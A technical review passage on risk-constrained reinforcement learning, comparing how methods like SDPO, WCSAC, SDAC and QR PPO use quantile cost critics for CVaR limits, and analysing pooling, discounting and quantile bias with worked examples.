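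This probably has little effect in SDPO. The reward advantage needs only the mean, which is 50 either way, and the training loss uses one sampled next state at a time, which produces the correct mixture. But using the formula to recover an action's cost distribution from a state-only critic would make the action look too safe.

In the main experiments, Zhang and Weng needed the nonlinear gradient only for constraints on reward, in random decision processes with 1,000 states and in stock trading. The ordinary policy gradient is enough for the cost limits in their robot navigation tasks.

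Differentiating a CVaR through a critic is more common off-policy. The 2021 version of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) used a critic that assumed normally distributed cost returns. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) added a version with an IQN. WCSAC samples stored states, draws an action from the current policy at each, and changes the policy to lower the critic's CVaR for that action, weighed against predicted reward and a bonus for randomness. The multiplier on CVaR rises when the critic's estimate exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Because WCSAC applies this update at every sampled state, it affects later actions as well as the first. WCSAC compares actions by their own tails, which failed in the two-action example, but this fits its stated criterion that the CVaR from every visited state-action pair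 must stay within the limit.

Several newer methods in this line also reuse stored data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) introduced COX-Q, which computes CVaR from the top outputs of several quantile critics. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* moves CVaR-CPO's critic into an off-policy algorithm so that it needs less data. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC; Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) has an IQN cost critic, but updates the multiplier using the CVaR of costs from actual episodes rather than the critic's estimate. An error in the critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction, but the multiplier will respond to the resulting violation.

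### Constraining moments instead of the tail

Another way around the gradient problem is to constrain something easier to differentiate. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, did this in SDAC, which limits the mean cost return plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

$$F(Z)=\mathbb{E}[Z]+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Std}[Z]\le d .$$

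φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The multiple is 0 at α = 1, about 1.27 at α = 0.25 and about 1.76 at α = 0.1.

SDAC gets both ingredients from a quantile cost critic with M outputs. The average of the outputs estimates the mean, and the average of their squares estimates the second moment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\approx\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2]\approx\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m^2 .$$

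The standard deviation is the square root of the difference between the second moment and the squared mean. For outputs of 1.5, 6.5, 12.5 and 17.5, the mean is 9.5 and the standard deviation is about 6.0, so F at α = 0.25 is about 17.2. Using the top output directly as the CVaR estimate would give 17.5.

F equals CVaR when the cost return is normally distributed, but rare accidents produce a very different distribution. The earlier policy, which incurs cost 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, F is about 63 while CVaR is 100, so using F in place of CVaR makes the constraint too lenient. At α = 0.25, F is about 48 while CVaR is 40, so the constraint is too strict.

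F can also rise when a policy improves. A policy that costs 100 in every episode has F = 100. If a tenth of its episodes instead cost 0, the mean falls to 90 but the standard deviation rises to 30, and F at α = 0.1 rises to about 143. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that F is not a coherent risk measure. Coherent measures satisfy a set of consistency rules, including that lower costs never count as higher risk. They suggest a CVaR constraint with an auxiliary variable, as Chow and colleagues used, but warn that this variable made training unstable in earlier experiments.

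The advantage of moments is that the mean and the second moment are both expectations, so an algorithm can differentiate each of them and combine the results with the chain rule. SDAC replaces the true moments with surrogates, approximations meant to hold close to the current policy, and builds a trust-region step from them:

1. It approximates the objective and each constraint F as linear in the change of θ, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence as quadratic.
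2. It finds the step that most improves the objective while keeping the divergence under its cap and every F under its limit.
3. It searches along that direction for a suitable step length.

If no policy within the cap satisfies all the constraints, SDAC takes a recovery step. It searches for the smallest step that reduces the violations while keeping the other constraints satisfied, and it leaves out the objective until a normal step is possible again. SDAC can therefore start from an unsafe policy, unlike SDPO.

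As printed, the surrogate for the second moment weights the squared cost return from each later state by γ^(2t), but it omits the product of past and future costs that also appears in the square of a whole episode's cost. Suppose the first step of an episode always costs 10 and the second costs either 0 or 10, depending on the action, without discounting. The squared total is 100 or 400, a difference of 300. The surrogate includes only the squared cost of the second step, which is 0 or 100, a difference of 100. Kim and colleagues state that the surrogates have the same gradients as the quantities they replace, but the printed formula does not in this example.

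SDAC combines a quantile cost critic with a trust-region update, but it does not constrain CVaR, and it is also off-policy. It stores steps from earlier policies in a replay buffer and uses them to update both the critics and the policy. When it builds multi-step targets for the critics, it reweights the stored actions by how likely the current policy is to take them.

### Adding the tail to the advantage

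QR PPO, the on-policy comparison method for BCPPO, has the simplest route into the update. It adds the critic's upper-tail average to the cost part of the PPO advantage. Hou and colleagues describe this only in words, but BCPPO's formula shows where the term would go:

$$A=\mathrm{norm}(A_r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{norm}(A_c+b\,T).$$

Here A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, T is the upper-tail average, b is the weight on T, and norm rescales a batch to mean 0 and variance 1. BCPPO itself replaces T with a penalty for disagreement among five cost critics, each of which predicts a single expected cost.

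QR PPO detaches T, so no gradient passes through the critic. T is then a fixed number for each sampled action, and PPO makes actions with a high T less likely. This avoids relying on the critic's slopes, as SDPO does. But it uses an action's own CVaR where the policy gradient theorem uses an expected cost, and that substitution favoured B in the two-action example. Adding the mean-cost advantage does not fix this. B's expected cost is 4 and A's is 50, so both terms favour B, even though choosing B more often raises the policy's CVaR over most of the range.

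T also lacks a baseline for each state. An advantage compares an action with the policy's average in the same state, whereas T is the full predicted tail cost. If a robot is among hazards where every action has a tail cost near 80, every action receives a large penalty, even though none is worse than the others. The missing baseline doesn't change an ordinary policy gradient on average, because the policy cannot make every action in a state less likely at once. In a finite batch it adds noise, because the update penalises whichever actions the policy happened to sample.

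How much any of this matters depends on the multiplier λ. In BCPPO, a controller updates λ after every batch from the error

$$e=\text{mean cost per step in the batch}-\text{limit}.$$

BCPPO's controller adjusts λ using the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error, and keeps λ between 0 and 50. It does not use a tail estimate. Hou and colleagues give no separate rule for QR PPO, but they describe QR PPO as a test of a quantile critic in place of BCPPO's disagreement penalty, which suggests that the two algorithms share a controller.

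If QR PPO updates λ from mean cost, it constrains mean cost even though it uses a CVaR estimate. With cost measured per episode for simplicity, the policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 that cost 100 has a mean cost of 10. This is below a limit of 25, so the error is negative and λ falls until it reaches zero. The entire cost term then disappears from the advantage, including a tail estimate of 100. In the BCPPO runs, λ was above zero in only 14.2% of logged policy updates, ranging from 0.1% on the Ant walking task to 27.9% on Hopper. Hou and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate constraint that stays active when λ is zero.

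### Changing the training data

A tail estimate can also influence training without entering the policy loss. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with PPO and used a quantile safety critic to choose the training conditions. The cost measured excessive tilt, legs folding too close to the body, and unwanted contact by the thighs and shanks.

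The critic has 32 outputs, and the risk score at each step is the average of the top two. The method averages these scores over each episode, and then over up to 128 recent episodes for each combination of terrain, difficulty and movement command. It then trains more often on combinations with high scores, and also on difficulty levels that the robot has practised little or not recently. A replay buffer stores the conditions of random events, such as a particular friction setting or push, and the method repeats those from high-scoring episodes more often. It runs them again with the current policy, so the policy still learns from fresh data.

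This approach has no gradient problem because it never differentiates the tail estimate. It also rescales the scores before comparing them, so underestimating every tail by the same factor would not change which terrain is chosen. But Ovinnikov and colleagues leave the PPO loss unchanged and set no CVaR limit. The method trains the policy more often in situations with high predicted risk, and safety can improve only through the ordinary task reward, which already penalises failures and collisions.

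| Method | Data used | Critic type | Quantity constrained | Route into the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO (2021) | On-policy | IQN | CVaR of reward or expected cost in the main experiments; the framework also allows CVaR of cost | Logarithmic barrier, with automatic differentiation through the critic for CVaR |
| CVaR-CPO | On-policy | Non-crossing quantile network | CVaR of cost | Learned quantiles locate the tail; sampled episodes reportedly supply the trust-region gradient |
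| QR PPO (2026) | On-policy | 32 fixed quantiles | Mean cost, if it shares BCPPO's controller | Upper-tail average added to the cost advantage without a gradient |
| Predictive Safety Curricula (2026) | On-policy | 32 fixed quantiles | None | Upper-tail average selects training conditions |
| SDAC (2023) | Off-policy | Fixed quantiles | Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | Moments enter a trust-region step |
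| WCSAC (2021, 2022) | Off-policy | Normal distribution or IQN | CVaR of cost from each visited state and action | Gradient through the critic; the critic's CVaR also sets the multiplier |

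## Is the critic's CVaR the CVaR that the constraint is about?

Most of the update rules above start from the CVaR that the critic predicts at one state, but the constraint limits the CVaR over all episodes together. The two can differ even if every quantile the critic predicts is exact.

### Many starts, one tail

Suppose half of all episodes start in state A, where the cost is always 0, and half start in state B, where the cost is 100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, a perfect critic gives a CVaR of 0 for A and 100 for B, which average to 50. But one episode in ten costs 100, so the CVaR over all episodes is 100. If the limit is 60, the critic's average meets it even though the policy violates the constraint.

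The average can be too low but never too high, which follows from the minimisation formula. Let S be the random start and C the cost of the episode. For any fixed threshold η, the expectation splits over the starts:

$$\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\mid S\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid S)\big].$$

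The inequality holds because the CVaR from each start is the minimum over η, so no single η can do better. Choosing the η that minimises the left side gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid S)\big].$$

In the example, η = 0 is best for the first start and η = 100 for the second. With a separate threshold for each start, the average is 50, while any shared threshold between 0 and 100 gives 100.

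The two sides are equal when the same threshold η is optimal for every initial state, as is always the case when there is only one. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) assumes a single initial state for simplicity and notes that its results extend easily to several. To give the CVaR of all episodes, the extension must use the same η for every initial state.

For non-negative costs, the pooled CVaR can be up to 1/α times the average of the per-start CVaRs, or ten times at α = 0.1. This is because the pooled CVaR is at most the mean cost divided by α, and the mean cost is at most the average of the CVaRs. The bound is reached at α = 0.1 if one start in ten always costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. The pooled CVaR is then 100, but each start has a fixed cost, so its CVaR equals its mean and the average of the CVaRs is 10. In this case, a limit on the average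 would be an ordinary mean-cost limit, whatever α is.

Real tasks can come close to this. In StaticEnv, the simplest robot task that Yang and colleagues used, the hazard and goal stay fixed and the robot starts each episode at a random position. Tetteh and Fleming draw a new layout for every test episode and always take the policy's mean action, which removes the policy's randomness. If the critic can predict from the first state that a layout is dangerous, much of the tail comes from differences between starting states, and averaging the critic's CVaR over those states hides it.

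Requiring every start to meet the limit separately does not fully solve the problem. If actions A and B from the earlier example were two equally likely starts, their CVaRs of 50 and 40 would both meet a limit of 50, but the pooled CVaR would again be 60. But if costs are non-negative and every start meets a limit d, the pooled CVaR is at most 2d. Let v be a start's VaR. Since the start's CVaR is at most d, its expected excess over v is at most α(d−v). Because 0 ≤ v ≤ d, its expected excess over d is at most αd. The same bound holds when we average over starts, so setting η = d in the formula shows that the pooled CVaR is at most d + d = 2d.

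### When averaging over starts is conservative

Zhang and Weng define SDPO's CVaR constraint as the mean of the CVaRs over start states and argue that this makes it safer. They compare this mean with the CVaR of the mean, which is no larger because CVaR is convex.

That is true, but "the mean" here is the average of the random costs from different starts. Take two independent starts that each cost 100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The average of their costs is 100 with probability 0.04, 50 with probability 0.32 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 70. The mean of the two CVaRs is 100, which is more conservative. The CVaR of the average is lower because a bad outcome at one start is often offset by a good one at the other. An episode has only one start, so this offsetting does not occur. For the cost of a randomly drawn episode, the mean of the CVaRs from each start is at most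 the overall CVaR, so SDPO's definition is the more lenient one.

Their argument for variance has the same problem. In the first two-start example, the variances are 0 and 1,600, which average to 800. The variance across all episodes is 900, because it also includes the variance of 100 between the two starts' mean costs. SDPO's general framework lets the constraint be any differentiable function of the distributions at all starts, so the constraint could use the pooled CVaR instead.

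Kim and colleagues raised a related objection to WCSAC, the off-policy method with a CVaR constraint. In their tests on four robot tasks, WCSAC's cost rates changed little between α = 0.25 and α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. They attribute this to WCSAC constraining an expectation of risk measures instead of a risk measure of the cost return. That explanation is plausible because, if a state already reveals most of the cost to come, the CVaR of that cost is close to its mean at every α. But the averaging doesn't always make α irrelevant. When Yang and colleagues tested the IQN version of WCSAC on their harder car task, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 32 to 20.

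### Pooling the quantiles

The repair is to combine the distributions before taking the tail:

1. Sample M starting states from the task's own starting distribution. If the critic takes an action as input, sample one from the policy at each start.
2. Collect all N predicted quantiles from every start into one list of MN values.
3. Sort the list and average the largest fraction α.

This works because the cost of a random episode follows a mixture of the distributions at the starts, and each value in the list represents an equal share of that mixture. With ten outputs per start, the safe start in the first example contributes ten zeros, and the risky one contributes eight zeros and two values of 100. The top tenth of the 20 values is the two 100s, so the estimate is 100. Averaging the top output from each start instead gives 50.

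Here an IQN has to sample levels from the whole range at each start, rather than use the usual shortcut of sampling only between 1−α and 1. The pooled tail begins at the same cost in every distribution, not at the same level. In the example, it contains the worst 20% of outcomes from the risky start and none from the safe one. Pooling samples from only the top tenth of each distribution and averaging them all would give 50 again.

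The sample can still miss rare dangerous starts. If one start in 20 is dangerous, a sample of 20 starts contains no dangerous ones about 36% of the time. Sampling more starts takes little compute in a simulator, because the critic can evaluate a start without running the episode. But the estimate then depends on the critic being accurate at starts the policy may never have run from. Pooling also can't add detail to the distribution for a single start.

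Another option is to add an artificial first state that transitions at random to one of the real start states, with zero cost and no discounting. Training the critic at this state on its outputs for all the start states teaches it the pooled distribution directly, although a finite set of outputs still limits how much detail it can represent.

SDAC, the off-policy trust-region method by Kim and colleagues, correctly pools starts for its own measure, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It averages the first and second moments over starts before computing the standard deviation. In the two-start example, the mean costs are 0 and 20 and the second moments are 0 and 2,000. These average to 10 and 1,000, so SDAC's measure over all episodes is about 63 at α = 0.1. Computing the measure at each start and then averaging would give about 45.

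### Discounted and undiscounted tails

Pooling gives the CVaR of the total the critic predicts. That total is usually discounted, but the limit usually applies to the undiscounted episode cost. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007 in the discounted total.

This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose each policy has accidents in 10% of its episodes and incurs no cost in the rest. In an accident episode, policy X incurs a cost of 1 on each of the first 30 steps, and policy Y incurs a cost of 1 on each of 100 steps starting at step 500.

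| Policy | CVaR of episode cost, α = 0.1 | CVaR of discounted cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 30 early steps with cost | 30 | 26 |
| Y: 100 late steps with cost | 100 | 0.4 |

An algorithm that looks at the discounted CVaR from the start would choose Y, whose accidents cost more than three times as much.

Rescaling the limit doesn't change this ranking. Yang and colleagues convert an episode budget d into a discounted one by assuming that cost accumulates evenly over an episode of length T. When T is also the maximum length, this gives

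$$\bar d=d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

For d = 25 and T = 1,000, the new limit is about 2.5. Judged from the start, policy Y passes easily at 0.4, although its accidents incur four times the original budget in cost. A policy that always incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first five steps fails at 4.9, although its episode cost is only 5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the even-cost assumption is not strictly correct and that early steps often have no cost.

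A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the mismatch. At γ = 0.999, a cost at step 500 keeps a weight of 0.61. But each bootstrapped update then shrinks the critic's error less, so training takes longer. A mismatch can also come from how the critic treats the end of an episode. Tetteh and Fleming's off-policy controller keeps bootstrapping when an episode stops at its time limit, so near the end its critic's predictions include costs from after the limit, which the episode total excludes.

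### A tail at every visited state

Yang and colleagues argue that their conversion should still be approximately right, because WCSAC evaluates the discounted cost from every stored state and action, not just from the start. This addresses part of the problem, since policy Y's accident has a discounted cost of about 63 when measured from step 500, which is large enough to affect the critic's estimate noticeably.

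Limiting the tail at every visited state is a different objective from limiting the tail of episode cost. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that choosing actions by their CVaR at each state can miss the policy with the best CVaR for the whole return. The paper's counterexample uses rewards, but a version with costs works the same way. Suppose 20% of episodes reach a junction and the rest cost nothing. At the junction, the robot can take a route that always costs 60, or a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

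At α = 0.1, the CVaR at the junction is 60 for the certain cost and 100 for the gamble, so the certain cost is better under a per-state rule. Over all episodes, the certain cost gives 60 in 20% of episodes, for a CVaR of 60, and the gamble gives 100 in 4% of episodes, for a CVaR of 40. With a limit of 50 on the CVaR over all episodes, the gamble is acceptable and the certain cost is not, but neither is acceptable if the limit applies at every state. The per-state rule uses the wrong tail fraction because only a fifth of episodes reach the junction, so the worst tenth of all episodes corresponds to the worst half of the outcomes there.

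Dynamic CVaR, which applies CVaR recursively at each step, is another objective. It would assign the gamble a value of 100 at the junction. Because reaching the junction is itself a tail event, the value at the start would also be 100, although the gamble costs 100 in only 4% of episodes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this compounding of bad outcomes as a drawback of dynamic risk. Lim and Malik showed that choosing actions by the CVaR of an ordinary return distribution is not guaranteed to find the best dynamic-CVaR policy either.

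WCSAC's implementation also differs from its criterion, which requires every visited state-action pair to meet the limit. The algorithm updates the multiplier using the average CVaR over states from the replay buffer, so low-risk states can offset high-risk ones. If an accident can happen only halfway through an episode, the states after it have no remaining risk and roughly halve the average. Yang and colleagues say replacing initial states with stored ones is valid under strong discounting or in very long episodes, where any visited state can count as a start. They also report that it works well in practice when those conditions don't hold.

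To keep the episode-level objective, the policy must depend on the cost already incurred, because that determines whether further cost would push the episode into the tail. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that depend on the current state, which is not enough in general. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes the standard solution, which extends the state so that an ordinary decision process can represent the problem. In practice, the addition is a threshold that moves as cost accumulates. Lim and Malik warn that this can make learning much less efficient, because the algorithm may need samples of the same transition under many different thresholds.

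SL-SAC, the off-policy method by Keswani and colleagues, fixes only part of the mismatch. It adjusts its multiplier according to the CVaR of complete episodes, which pools the starts and removes the discount. But the policy gradient still penalises the critic's CVaR at each stored state. At the junction, a larger multiplier would push the policy harder towards the guaranteed cost of 60, which raises the episode CVaR that the multiplier is meant to reduce.

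## Why are the highest learned quantiles biased, and how can their calibration be tested?

The critic's CVaR estimate can be wrong even when every training target is the true cost return of a complete episode. This is true even if every episode starts in the same state and the limit applies to the discounted cost return, so that the critic predicts exactly the constrained quantity. The error arises because the critic has few outputs near the top of the distribution, few samples to fit them, and usually a loss whose minimum is not quite at the quantile.

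An exponentially distributed cost return with mean 1 is a good test case because its quantiles and CVaR have simple formulas. The τ-quantile is −ln(1−τ), and the CVaR at tail probability α is 1 − ln α. At α = 0.05, VaR is 3.00 and CVaR is 4.00.

### Too few levels

A critic with 32 outputs, each exactly equal to its quantile, would estimate the CVaR at α = 0.05 as 3.61 instead of 4.00, because it averages the two outputs with levels of at least 0.95, which are 3.06 and 4.16. More than half of the shortfall arises because these two outputs represent the worst 6.25% of outcomes rather than the worst 5%, and the true average of that 6.25% is 3.77. The rest arises because each output is the median of its slice of the distribution, which is below the slice's average in a tail that thins out. For the top slice, the median is 4.16 and the average is 4.47.

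| Tail fraction α | True CVaR | Outputs with level at least 1−α | Top αN outputs, rounded up | Fractional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | none available | 4.16 | 4.16 |

At α = 0.1, the level rule is the most accurate because two errors partly cancel. It averages only the worst 9.4% of outcomes, which raises the estimate, while using medians lowers it. At α = 0.01, every available estimate is a quarter too low.

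Using more outputs reduces the bias. With 200, the estimate at α = 0.05 is 3.96. For this distribution, the top output is 0.31 below the average of its slice however many outputs there are, but the slice makes up less of the tail as the number of outputs grows. Critics used in practice often have few outputs. Tetteh and Fleming built an off-policy controller with 16 outputs per critic. It averages the top four, so it penalises the worst 25% of predicted outcomes, but they evaluate the finished policies on the worst 10% of episodes.

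Rare accidents cause larger errors. If an episode costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, the 0.984-quantile is 0. All 32 outputs are then correctly 0, so the CVaR estimate is 0 at every α. The true CVaR is 20 at α = 0.05 and 100 at α = 0.01. If the probability rises to 0.02, the top output jumps to 100 and the estimate at α = 0.05 to 50, above the true value of 40.

*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proves that M equally weighted values cannot represent an event with probability below 1/M, whatever loss trains them. In the example with probability 0.01, moving one output to 100 would make CVaR correct at α = 0.01, but at α = 1/32 the estimate would be 100 when the true value is 32.

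Their alternative is a critic that learns a smoothed density of the return, from which it can draw any number of samples. On a test problem with a catastrophe of probability 0.005, it estimated that probability far better than critics with 128 equally weighted values. Its estimate of the tail's shape was less accurate. When they fitted the density network to a fixed set of samples, the three runs estimated the catastrophe's probability at between 0.0067 and 0.011 and made the spread of catastrophic outcomes 13 to 15 times too wide. These experiments used rewards, not costs.

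An IQN has no fixed grid, so it avoids the errors in the table if its outputs are accurate at every level. But with 32 uniform draws per transition, 72% of transitions provide no training above level 0.99. The network's outputs there depend largely on how it extrapolates from lower levels.

### Too few samples

For n independent samples, the variance of an estimated quantile q is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q)^2},$$

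where f(q) is the density of the cost return at the quantile. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, give a derivation. The numerator gets smaller towards the top of the distribution, but the squared density usually shrinks faster. For the exponential cost, the density at the τ-quantile is 1−τ, so the variance is τ/((1−τ)n). That is 1/n at the median and 49/n at level 0.98. With 100 samples, the median has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the top output of the 32-output critic has one of about 0.8.

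Small samples also introduce bias. With 20 samples, the largest sample minimizes the pinball loss for both of the top two outputs. It averages 3.60, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so on average the lower output is too high (it should be 3.06) and the upper one is too low (it should be 4.16). Their mean underestimates the CVaR of 4.00.

Ding and colleagues point out that no quantile estimator is unbiased for every distribution. They prove that the bias of a sample quantile shrinks faster than 1/√n, but only for levels that stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1 and where the density has a positive lower bound. The proof therefore does not cover a critic whose highest quantile level moves closer to 1 as the critic gains outputs.

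Two papers from 2026 study how this noise depends on the number of quantiles m when the quantiles must also satisfy the Bellman equation. Both evaluate a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions, using a simulator that provides n independent samples of the reward and next state for every state-action pair. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, July 2026) bounds the largest error over all states and quantile levels by a multiple of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Under this bound, going from 32 to 128 quantiles requires four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

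They also showed that, for fixed m and growing n, their estimator is semiparametrically efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance. A better learning rule therefore cannot remove the noise at the extreme levels, which comes from the limited data.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the factor √m is sometimes avoidable. If every reward density stays above some positive value over its whole range, the error at the worst level shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of quantiles. If the densities instead fall to zero at the ends of the range, the root-mean-square error over all levels still shrinks at that rate, but the bound on the worst-level error again grows as √m. They constructed a two-state problem in which no estimator can avoid this growth, up to logarithmic factors. The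 unstable quantile in that problem is the lowest, but reversing the rewards would make it the highest.

CVaR averages over several levels, so the root-mean-square result is more relevant when the tail contains many outputs. When α is close to 1/m, the estimate depends on one or two extreme outputs, so the worst-level result matters more.

Neither paper covers the usual safety cost of 0 or 1 per step, because both assume that rewards have a continuous density. If a cost return is 100 with 6% probability and 0 otherwise, its 0.95-quantile is 100. But a sample of 100 outcomes has a 44% chance of containing five or fewer costly ones, which makes the sample quantile 0. The estimate therefore switches between 0 and 100 instead of varying around the true value. Cheng and colleagues also bound the error from using only m quantile levels by 1/(1−γ) times the largest rise in a true quantile function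 across 1/(2m) of probability. A jump from 0 to 100 is a rise of 100 for any m, so more levels would not tighten that bound.

### A smoothed loss has a different minimum

Most quantile critics use the quantile Huber loss, which Dabney and colleagues made quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ. If the cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the 0.95-quantile is 10. With κ = 1 and a prediction q between 9 and 10, the zero-cost outcomes push the prediction down with strength 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The costly outcomes push it up with strength 0.1 × 0.95 × (10−q), which weakens as q approaches 10. The two balance at q = 9.53, below the true quantile of 10.

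If κ is larger than every error, both forces are proportional to distance:

$$0.045\,q=0.095\,(10-q),\qquad q=6.79 .$$

This value is the 0.95-expectile. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines expectiles as the minimisers of an asymmetric squared loss, which makes the 0.5-expectile the mean. Unlike quantiles, expectiles depend on how far outcomes lie from them, and in a long upper tail they can be much lower than the quantiles at the same levels. For the exponential cost, the top two outputs of the 32-output critic would average 2.92 if they were expectiles and 3.61 if they were exact quantiles, while the true CVaR is 4.00.

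The units of cost therefore affect what the critic learns. With κ = 1, dividing the costs in the example by 10 reduces the largest error to 1, and the critic predicts 0.68 where the quantile is 1, which is 32% too low. Multiplying the original costs by 10 instead gives a prediction of 99.5 where the quantile is 100. In general, the minimiser lies within κ of a quantile, because at any greater distance the outcomes on the far side of the quantile contribute their full pinball gradient, which moves the prediction back. A threshold of 1 is harmless for cost returns in the hundreds, but it gives no useful guarantee if costs have been rescaled to around 1.

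*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) notes that several distributional methods fix the threshold κ at 1 and neglect its effect. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic et al., 2025) reports an average quantile loss of 0.0003 to 0.0004 for a 32-output critic trained off-policy with κ = 1 on a robot navigation task. A typical error must have been a few hundredths or less, far below the threshold, so the critic probably learned something close to expectiles.

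*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) gives another reason not to treat the two losses as interchangeable: the Huber version may not have a unique minimum. If an outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, every prediction from −0.5 to 0.5 has the same minimum loss at level 0.5 with κ = 0.5. The plain pinball loss also lacks a unique minimum in this case, since any value from −1 to 1 is a median.

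A smaller threshold, or costs on a larger scale, reduces the bias but brings back more of the pinball loss's abrupt change of slope.

### Similar states and sparse costs

In a task with continuous states, the agent rarely visits the same state twice, so the critic has at most one sampled cost return for most states. It can learn a distribution only by combining samples from states that the network represents similarly, which can mix returns from states whose true distributions differ.

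For instance, a robot may pass two positions that its sensors barely distinguish. The remaining cost is always 0 at the first, but at the second, beside a blind corner, it is 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. If one visit in 20 is to the corner, only 1% of the combined outcomes cost 100. A network that treats the positions as identical then predicts 0 for all 32 quantiles at both, although CVaR at the corner is 100 at α = 0.1. If the two positions are equally common, 10% of the combined outcomes cost 100, and the network predicts a CVaR of 100 even at the safe position.

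An expected-cost critic that also failed to distinguish the positions would predict 1 in the first case, which at least reflects some danger. The quantile estimate reflects none, because the gradient of the pinball loss doesn't depend on how far the costly outcomes are from the estimate. Longer training or a larger network can separate the positions if the observations differ and the data contain enough accidents at the corner.

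When most episodes have zero cost, upper quantiles can be uninformative even without mixing. If 3% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, the 0.95-quantile is 0, which is below the mean of 3, while CVaR at α = 0.05 is 60. The correct value is then 0 for nearly all of the critic's outputs, and the CVaR estimate depends on the few outputs above level 0.97.

Enwerem and colleagues reported a related problem, in which the violation costs in batches from their replay buffer had so little weight at the high end that upper quantiles coincided with the mean. They computed CVaR from these sampled costs and added it to the training loss as a penalty. Their critic predicted a separate cost based on distance to the goal, so the problem was in the sampled costs rather than the outputs of a trained network.

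They responded with kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed cost with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. This puts some probability above the largest observed cost, but the width of the curves determines how much, so the estimate cannot show how bad an unseen accident would be. Their published results for tail fractions of 0.1 and 0.05 are identical on every measure, as one would expect if the estimated tail hardly depended on α.

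Another response is to train on costly transitions more often. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost. Compared with uniform sampling, this raises their frequency relative to other transitions by a factor of about 4.3. Suppose an action leads to a cost of 100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, and the costly outcomes fall in that top tenth. They then make up about 8% of the training samples for that action. Unless the loss reweights the samples, the critic's 0.95 quantile estimate rises from the correct value of 0 to 100. The distortion is small in a nearly deterministic simulator, where the state and action largely determine the next cost.

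### Testing the critic on fresh episodes

The training loss is a poor measure of any of these errors. For the exponential cost, the pinball loss averaged over 32 correct outputs is about 0.25, and moving the top output from 4.16 to 3.06 raises that average by less than 0.2%. Accuracy measures that cover all quantile levels can also hide errors at the highest ones. Keswani and colleagues state that the IQN cost critic in SL-SAC, their off-policy method, closely tracks the true cost distribution. They define its error as the root-mean-square gap over all levels. An error of 10 confined to the top 5% of levels would add only 2.2 to that measure.

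A direct test compares predictions with what happens. On-policy training provides fresh episodes for this in every iteration:

1. Before training the critic on the new batch, record its predicted quantiles and CVaR at the start of each episode.
2. Compute the cost return of each episode with the same discount factor and the same treatment of time limits as the critic's targets.
3. Count how many cost returns exceed the predicted quantile for their own starting state.

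The order matters because fitting the pinball loss makes the training data look calibrated. After fitting 20 samples, the top output equals the largest sample, so none of them exceeds it. A fresh sample from any continuous distribution exceeds the largest of 20 earlier ones with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, compared with the intended exceedance rate of 1.6%.

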